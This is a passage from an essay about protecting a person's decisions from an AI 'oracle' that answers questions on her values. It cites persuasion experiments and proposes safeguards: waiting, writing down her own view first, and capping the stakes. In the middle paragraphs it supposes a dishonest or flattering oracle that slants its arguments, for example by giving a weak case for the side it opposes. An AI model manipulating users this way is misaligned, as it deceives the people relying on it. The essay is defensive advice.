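She could also wait before acting. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on people who had discussed policies five to ten months earlier had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. If the original donors had waited that long, they might have kept most of the extra money they gave.

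But influence doesn't always fade this fast. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Most people probably forget a chat about policy, but Ana may keep thinking about a verdict on her deepest values or ask for it again. A delay also doesn't separate true answers from false ones, because people forget good arguments too.

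A more demanding safeguard is to treat the verdict only as a hypothesis. Ana could write down her own view first, then ask the oracle for the best cases for yes and for no, and learn its prediction only after studying both. If she changes her mind, she can say which argument changed it and look for replies from people who have never used the oracle. This gives her a chance to judge the reasons herself, which people in the experiments apparently didn't do by default. But the oracle still influences her through the arguments it selects. A dishonest one could give her a weak case for the side it opposes, so she would do better to get at least one case from another source.

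Finally, Ana can limit what she decides on the basis of these answers. She might allow them to direct a small part of her savings, but never an irreversible decision, a decision about someone else's life, or the goals of another AI. Such a limit works against dishonest, flattering and mistaken oracles alike, because it caps the damage whatever the cause. It has to cover all the answers together. If each answer may direct 5% of what remains, ten answers can direct

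1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

of her savings. A limit on spending also doesn't stop the answers from changing her opinions, and once they have, she may want to raise the limit and feel that the decision is entirely her own. She could set it before she asks her first question, and give a friend who hasn't read any of the answers the power to refuse an increase.
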